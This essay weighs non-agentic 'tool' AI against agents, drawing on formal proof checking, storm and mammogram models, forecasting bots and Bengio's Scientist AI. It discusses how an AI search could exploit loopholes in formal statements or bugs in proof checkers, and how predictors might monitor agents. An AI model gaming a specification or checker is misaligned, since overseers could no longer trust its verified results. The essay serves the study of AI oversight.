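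Bob could still ask how this saves the world, but proofs about software have a more obvious use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, a kind of work that used to take experts years. Bob's complaint that his colleagues rarely had a theorem ready doesn't apply here, because people know in advance what they want to prove about software, for example that no input of a certain size can crash a program.

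These results make it hard to argue that an oracle restricted to checked proofs would be useless. They don't meet the requirement set in the dialogue, a way to protect the world from other dangerous AIs, though secure software might help. Yudkowsky himself took the Riemann proof as a warning. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him as expecting the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including building better AI.

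The systems that find such proofs are also very unlike Alice's sealed box. About 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours on OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). A proof checker tests only the proof the agents submit, not what they did to produce it.

### Proving the wrong statement

A proof checker guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement means what they intended. Suppose a hospital wants scheduling software and asks for a proof that "no patient on the list waits more than ten weeks". A program that removes untreated patients from the list in their tenth week would have a valid proof, because the loophole is in the statement.

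The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a simpler example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Two lines of Lean appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would discover this error because nobody could prove the statement. An error that made the statement too easy to prove would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept the proof.

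Checking a statement can itself be a lot of work. The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case because experts had already vetted a formal version of it. The statement of another 2026 result, the classification of finite simple groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, about 38 came with code that didn't state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had never said that it did.

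The risk grows when an AI also writes the formal version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, warn that an AI translating a written proof into Lean can change the proof's meaning to get something that compiles. They found that OpenAI's Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written proof. The Lean proof is still valid, but it doesn't verify the written one.

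### Bugs in the checker

The checker is a program, so a search could also exploit its bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), the proof relied on a bug in the part of Lean that checks proofs. The proof also passed a week-old version of the main independent checker because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour of receiving the bug report.

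This is weak evidence that AI provers look for such bugs by themselves, even though it looks like a textbook loophole. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has never seen an agent try to exploit Lean's bugs unless somebody explicitly asked it to. He also supervised Claude as it wrote a new checker and proved it consistent, and the community used this checker on the Riemann proof. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the remaining worry as bugs in the software that compiles and runs the checker, so Lean also includes a version in a second programming language.

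Proofs about software have similar limits. Anthropic's no-crash proofs cover 239 entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes and a model of one kind of computer, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that running many test inputs through a verified version of zlib, a data compression program, exposed a memory error in the Lean software that ran it. An attacker who can't break the verified program can look for errors in software the proof doesn't cover.

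### Storms and mammograms

Google DeepMind's hurricane model, which predicts where a storm will go and how strong it will become, doesn't need a checker or a short list of allowed answers to keep it from manipulating people. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026), its three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. Michael Lowry, in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), found that it had also predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts that season, by up to 30% at five days.

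Loophole-seeking barely arises with a storm-forecasting model. The model represents air and water but not the people who read its forecasts, so it cannot work out what a forecast would make them do. Even if it could, no forecast would change the storm's path, so developers can safely score the model against the measured path.

AI reading of mammograms is slightly less isolated, because doctors act on the result. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports a Swedish randomized trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, while pairs of radiologists without it detected 73.8%. The AI-supported group had no more false alarms.

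A network that sees only an X-ray has no model of the radiologist, but careless retraining could still reward it for how the radiologist reacts to its scores. If it gives a woman a low score, she may not have the biopsy that would prove the score wrong. Developers who counted every untested woman as healthy would therefore reward the network for missing cancers. They can avoid this by following the women for longer, as the trial did when it counted cancers that appeared between screenings.

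A network can also learn a shortcut from its training images. If most of the cancer cases came from one hospital, the network might score well by recognizing that hospital's scanner. Testing on images from other hospitals would expose this loophole in the training score, and the network wouldn't adapt to hide it.

A narrow predictor loses much of this safety once someone searches for the inputs it scores highest, as happened with the aerodynamic model in the wing experiments. Forecasters and radiologists mostly avoid this problem because their inputs come from actual storms and patients.

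## Can non-agentic systems compete with agents?

Forecasters and radiologists want only a prediction from their models. For most other work, people want the job done, and they can choose between a system that advises them and one that acts. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes two separate claims. The economic claim is that people will prefer agents because waiting for a person is slow and costly. The technical claim is that agents will also be more intelligent, and therefore better than oracles even at answering questions, which is all an oracle does. Laws or customs could offset the economic advantage, but if the technical claim is right, oracles will still give worse answers than agents.

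### The cost of waiting for a person

Gwern bases the economic claim on Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps take up more of the total time. If a person accounts for half the delay in a stock-trading system, improving the software can at most double the system's speed.

Suppose the hospital's software takes 10 seconds to propose a new appointment after a cancellation, and a clerk takes 50 seconds to approve it. Making the software ten times faster cuts the total from 60 seconds to 51, while removing the clerk's approval cuts it to 10. With 1,000 cancellations a day, removing the approval would also save about 14 hours of clerks' time daily.

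Involving a person can worsen a system's results as well as slow it down. Gwern's example is advanced chess, in which each player uses a chess program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the players mostly chose among moves the program suggested. From around 2007, more and more wins came from exploiting mistakes by the opposing human, including clicks on the wrong square. Eventually, people had little to do except prepare openings.

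Gwern allows that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the move to agents, but expects the economic pressure to adopt them to persist. But that pressure should vary widely between tasks. Getting a clerk's approval takes most of the time needed to rebook an appointment, while a week of review by managers adds about 4% to a reorganization of surgery that takes six months to carry out. The economic case for agents is therefore strongest for small, frequent decisions and weakest for rare, important ones.

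### Does choosing its own data make a system smarter?

Some data are much more informative than others. Suppose a drug kills bacteria in a dish above some dose between 0 and 1,000 milligrams and fails below it. A system that learns from records of randomly chosen doses needs on the order of 1,000 of them to locate the cutoff to within a milligram. A system that picks each dose itself can test 500 first, then 250 or 750, and halve the range every time. It needs only ten tests, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Real experiments are noisier, but the same principle applies.

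Gwern finds similar gains at every level of a system. A network can choose which parts of its input to focus on, how long to compute, which examples to train on and which documents to look up. It can also choose actions and learn from the results. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves in recorded Go games, which made it about as strong as a professional. It then played against itself, reached positions that no human game had contained, and became superhuman.

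Gwern also offers a short proof that the best possible agent must be at least as good as the best possible tool, since an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer. This is true because the possible agents include ones that act only as tools, but it doesn't show how large the difference is or whether engineers will find the better system. Gwern adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful.

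These choices also differ in what they affect. AlphaGo searched only over outcomes on a Go board. Choosing which hospital records to read changes nothing for patients, but postponing half of their operations to see what happens would harm some of them. The technical claim is a reason to let a system make all three kinds of choice, but only the third requires searching over outcomes in the world.

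Bengio and colleagues accept much of the claim and try to separate out the safe part. In their design, explicit code outside the predictor can search databases or run programs, but only to reduce the error on the current question. If a learned component selects the searches, its training must define success as a better fit to the predictor's target, not as any effect on the world. The code or a person decides whether to run a real experiment.

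Some evidence also suggests that agents don't yet gain much from their own experience during a task. The research group Epoch AI had models play the card game *Earthborne Rangers* repeatedly. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 outscored GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, but only because they started from higher scores. Epoch AI saw no sign that the ability to learn during a task had improved over the year. The test covered only one game and didn't measure gains from acting during training, which is how AlphaGo improved.

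### The forecasts of 2012

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagreed about what people would build. In a passage that Gwern reproduces, Karnofsky wrote that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". Yudkowsky replied that it was not obvious that people would or should develop AGI as a tool.

For about a decade, events favored Karnofsky's view. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it answered questions on a wide range of subjects but left people to use the answers. Early testers of GPT-4 had to coax it through tasks that required a little initiative. Many people who had followed the debate were surprised that a system could be so general and do so little by itself. But hobbyists soon began running such models in loops, and developers began training them to act.

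By 2026, the leading models could work for long periods without a person choosing each step. In May, Claude Opus 4.7 finished the video game *Pokémon Red* after about 112,000 steps, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a review of forecasts for the year. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem ran for more than three days.

Test scores show that acting is partly a separate skill. The first two ARC-AGI tests consist of puzzles in which a model has to infer a rule from a few examples, while the third consists of games that the model has to explore. ARC Prize's *Results* for October and November 2026 include these scores:

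| Model | ARC-AGI-1 (puzzles) | ARC-AGI-2 (harder puzzles) | ARC-AGI-3 (games) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |

Inkling 2 Small solves nearly as many of the easier puzzles as GPT-6.2 but does very poorly at the games. A model can therefore be good at answering without being good at acting. This supports Karnofsky's view that the two skills are separable, though the lower-scoring models are also smaller or cheaper, so lack of agency isn't the only difference. The best models have both skills, and none of the leading companies chose to stop at models that only answer well.

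Karnofsky was right that very general tools were possible, and they did come before agents. But his expectation that AI would be built as tools by default held only until developers could make agents work. Yudkowsky was right to doubt that expectation, though his argument that a powerful planner would be hard to build didn't imply that chatbots would come first.

### Forecasting with and without a search loop

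Forecasting is a good test of the technical claim because the final output is only a probability, and it has little effect on the events being forecast. For example, one question in the spring 2026 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and a bot's answer was very unlikely to change the number.

Metaculus compares a team of its best bots with a team of professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question against the professionals, where zero would be a tie:

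| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference is far too small to distinguish from chance (*p* = 0.935). Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Summer Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to everyone.

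Few of the leading bots are pure oracles. In July, Cassi AI's system led ForecastBench, another forecasting test. It breaks a question into smaller ones, writes search queries, retrieves recent articles and filters them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Several models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and produces the final number. Torchcast, whose systems led a preliminary ranking, uses a team of agents. (The comparison with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, is approximate because the institute last collected their forecasts in 2024.)

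Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) estimates how much these wrappers add. In the fall 2025 tournament, the top five bots with elaborate wrappers beat a simple baseline by 5 to 11 points per question, with both the bots and the baseline running GPT-5. Since new models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, the wrappers added as much as roughly six to twelve months of model improvement.

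This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because Metaculus picked the five best bots after seeing the results. The baseline was also more than a bare model, since its software gave it current news and combined five forecasts. In another experiment that Metaculus cites, removing search from a forecasting system multiplied its squared error by 3.6. A model without search has no current news, so this result shows the value of having recent information more than the value of choosing what to retrieve. Better evidence for Gwern's argument comes from a comparison in which repeated searches, each guided by the last, beat a single retrieval.

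More searching usually means more computation. Prize-winning bots in fall 2025 made about 28 model calls per question, while the others made about seven. Some of those calls produced extra forecasts to average, which doesn't require choosing anything.

By spring 2026, the link between wrappers and success was harder to see. Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best* compared 33 features of the bots and their development with scores, mostly for about 40 bots. Scores had a correlation of 0.20 with the number of model calls and 0.19 with the number of research sources. No feature had a statistically significant effect after correction for testing so many. With so few bots, the analysis could easily have missed a useful feature. But simple bots that made a single forecast with a leading model had reached the top five in earlier seasons, so the choice of model often mattered more than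 the wrapper.

The forecasting evidence supports a modest version of the technical claim. A competitive oracle needs current information and probably benefits from choosing what to look up next, but it doesn't need to control anything it predicts. The Tesla bot can run any number of searches without gaining a way to build or hide cars, provided that its search tool is read-only.

### A predictor beside an agent

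Bengio and colleagues argue that safety need not reduce accuracy. Greater ability helps a system rewarded for outcomes find better loopholes. Their predictor instead incurs a loss whenever its probabilities differ from those the evidence supports, including when it gives falsely reassuring answers about harm. Training it to be more accurate should therefore leave less room for deception.

So far this is an argument about incentives, and no competitive system has demonstrated it. The paper treats good predictive performance as a separate requirement, which depends on how well a network can approximate the ideal probabilities. In an April 2026 interview, Bengio suggested that the design might even be more capable than current models. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, asked why AI companies weren't investing in it. Bengio answered that he hadn't yet published the mathematics and that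 fierce competition kept the companies focused on small changes to their existing methods. Both explanations are plausible, but he could have given them even if the design were worse. LawZero had raised about $35 million, and a full-scale model would cost billions.

A predictor may not have to replace agents to be useful, because it can serve as their guardrail. The agent does the work that customers pay for, and the predictor can replace some of the human checks. This answers much of the economic objection, because a machine's check could take far less time than a clerk's 50 seconds. But the firm still pays for a second model, loses some legitimate actions to false alarms, and has a reason to raise the threshold for blocking actions when a competitor does.

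Bengio has called the pull toward automating work and cutting costs "irresistible" (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*).

### Would a slow oracle be enough?

Another defense of oracles is that people could reserve them for the most important questions, even if agents took most of the market. The essay *An AI-in-a-box success model* argues that people could use a safe oracle profitably even if the precautions made it expensive. They would write the long-term plan themselves, divide it into steps and ask the oracle only technical questions whose answers they could test quickly.

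In the essay's example, operators ask an oracle for an understandable method of predicting short-term share prices, and reward it only after the method has made money. They use the profits to monitor other AI projects and try to persuade dangerous ones to stop. The essayist calls this plan "lame", and its last step is missing. The useful idea is that people keep control of the plan, so the oracle doesn't have to choose a strategy for them.

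A slow oracle would suit a hospital deciding whether to rebuild its surgical wing, since a month's delay would hardly matter. It would be less useful against a rival, because important questions are sometimes also urgent. Its answers may come too late if another group builds a dangerous agent first, or if an agent can design weapons and defenses faster than people can question the oracle.

The essay's author doubts that a system could be both powerful and non-agentic, so the essay is weaker support for non-agentic AI than it first appears. The proposed oracle is an agent that pursues only its reward for the current question. One commenter pointed out that such an agent could still produce good long-term plans if they earned that reward, but knew of no way to verify that the agent pursued nothing else.

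### Favoring tools by law

If agents have an economic advantage, a firm that voluntarily keeps people in charge may lose customers to one that doesn't. Some researchers therefore want governments to change the rules for everyone. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes closing the "gates" to AI that is smarter than humans, autonomous and general-purpose, and building powerful tools instead. He cites controls on nuclear technology, space weapons and the biological engineering of humans as precedents.

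The proposal would still allow most uses of AI. A protein predictor is narrow, and a system that answers general questions needn't be autonomous. The hospital could keep its forecasts and its ranked list of schemes, but it couldn't put a superhuman agent in charge.

In *The Hopium Wars*, physicist Max Tegmark opposes a race between countries to build AGI and favors safety standards that would leave room for tool AI. He argues against the idea that a coalition of democracies should build advanced AI quickly and use its lead to bring other countries into line. He takes "scaling quickly" to mean racing to AGI. In the discussion that followed, he expected reasonable standards to ban unrestricted superhuman assistants but permit more limited ones.

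Critics pointed out that a government could enforce the standards on consumer products while secretly building an agent for its military, so self-interest wouldn't be enough without inspections or trust. They also objected that Tegmark defines tool AI partly as AI that people can control. That is easy to establish for a protein predictor but much harder for a general assistant, because whether people can control one is still disputed.

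A legal definition of an agent would have to cover models, the software around them and how they are used, since a short program can turn a permitted predictor into an agent. That makes enforcement harder than counting large data centers. But a rule could change what hospitals buy even if some hobbyists ignored it. If the law required a manager's approval for certain decisions, no hospital could legally gain an advantage over its competitors by removing the manager.

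Bengio also told Wiblin that countries should agree to develop advanced AI safely, share the benefits, and not use it to dominate others. He wants this because he now thinks a small group seizing power through AI is probably more likely than an accidental loss of control, and an honest predictor would do little to prevent such a seizure.

### Bengio's turn toward agency

In the same interview, Bengio agreed with Wiblin's suggestion that the Scientist AI was more compatible with agency than people had appreciated. He attributed part of the misunderstanding to his own earlier presentations, which had focused on predictors without goals. After the guardrail, LawZero plans to build an agent on the same principles. Bengio said that the mathematics behind the predictor's safety could, with modified training, give an agent the same kind of guarantee.

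The starting point is a question that the predictor can already answer. For each action *a*, one can ask for

*Q*(*G* and *S* | do(*a*))

where *G* means that the user's goal is achieved, *S* means that a safety goal is achieved, and *Q* is the predictor's probability. Bengio said that answers to such questions are enough to produce a policy, a rule for choosing actions. The simplest policy takes the action with the highest probability. That is an outcome rule, so the search has returned.

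Suppose the user's goal is again a recorded wait below ten weeks, and the safety goal is only that the hospital breaks none of its rules. With the phone call scheme forbidden, the agent chooses the letter scheme, which has a 95% chance of success, over opening the theaters, which has a 70% chance. The five-step program would make the same choice, so an honest predictor doesn't prevent the agent from choosing the scheme.

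A milder policy might choose actions at random in proportion to their scores. If text reminders scored 10% and app reminders 6%, the agent would pick the letter scheme 52% of the time and the theaters 39%. But if another program supplied nine more variations on the letter scheme, each with the same score, the agent would pick one of the ten about 92% of the time.

Honesty does help if people state the safety goal more broadly. If *S* means that no patient who still needs surgery loses a place on the list, an honest predictor gives the letter scheme almost no chance of satisfying it, whatever it is called, so opening the theaters ranks first. A system trained for approval might instead have learned to describe the letter scheme as harmless. But the agent will still search for gaps in the broader wording, such as leaving patients on the list without ever offering them a date.

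Bengio told Wiblin that the guarantee concerns harm an AI would do "of its own accord", because of implicit or uncontrolled goals. A loophole in a goal that people wrote down is a different kind of failure. The July safety case doesn't cover the planned agent. So the argument that a system won't look for loopholes because it doesn't search applies to the predictor inside that agent, but not to the agent itself.
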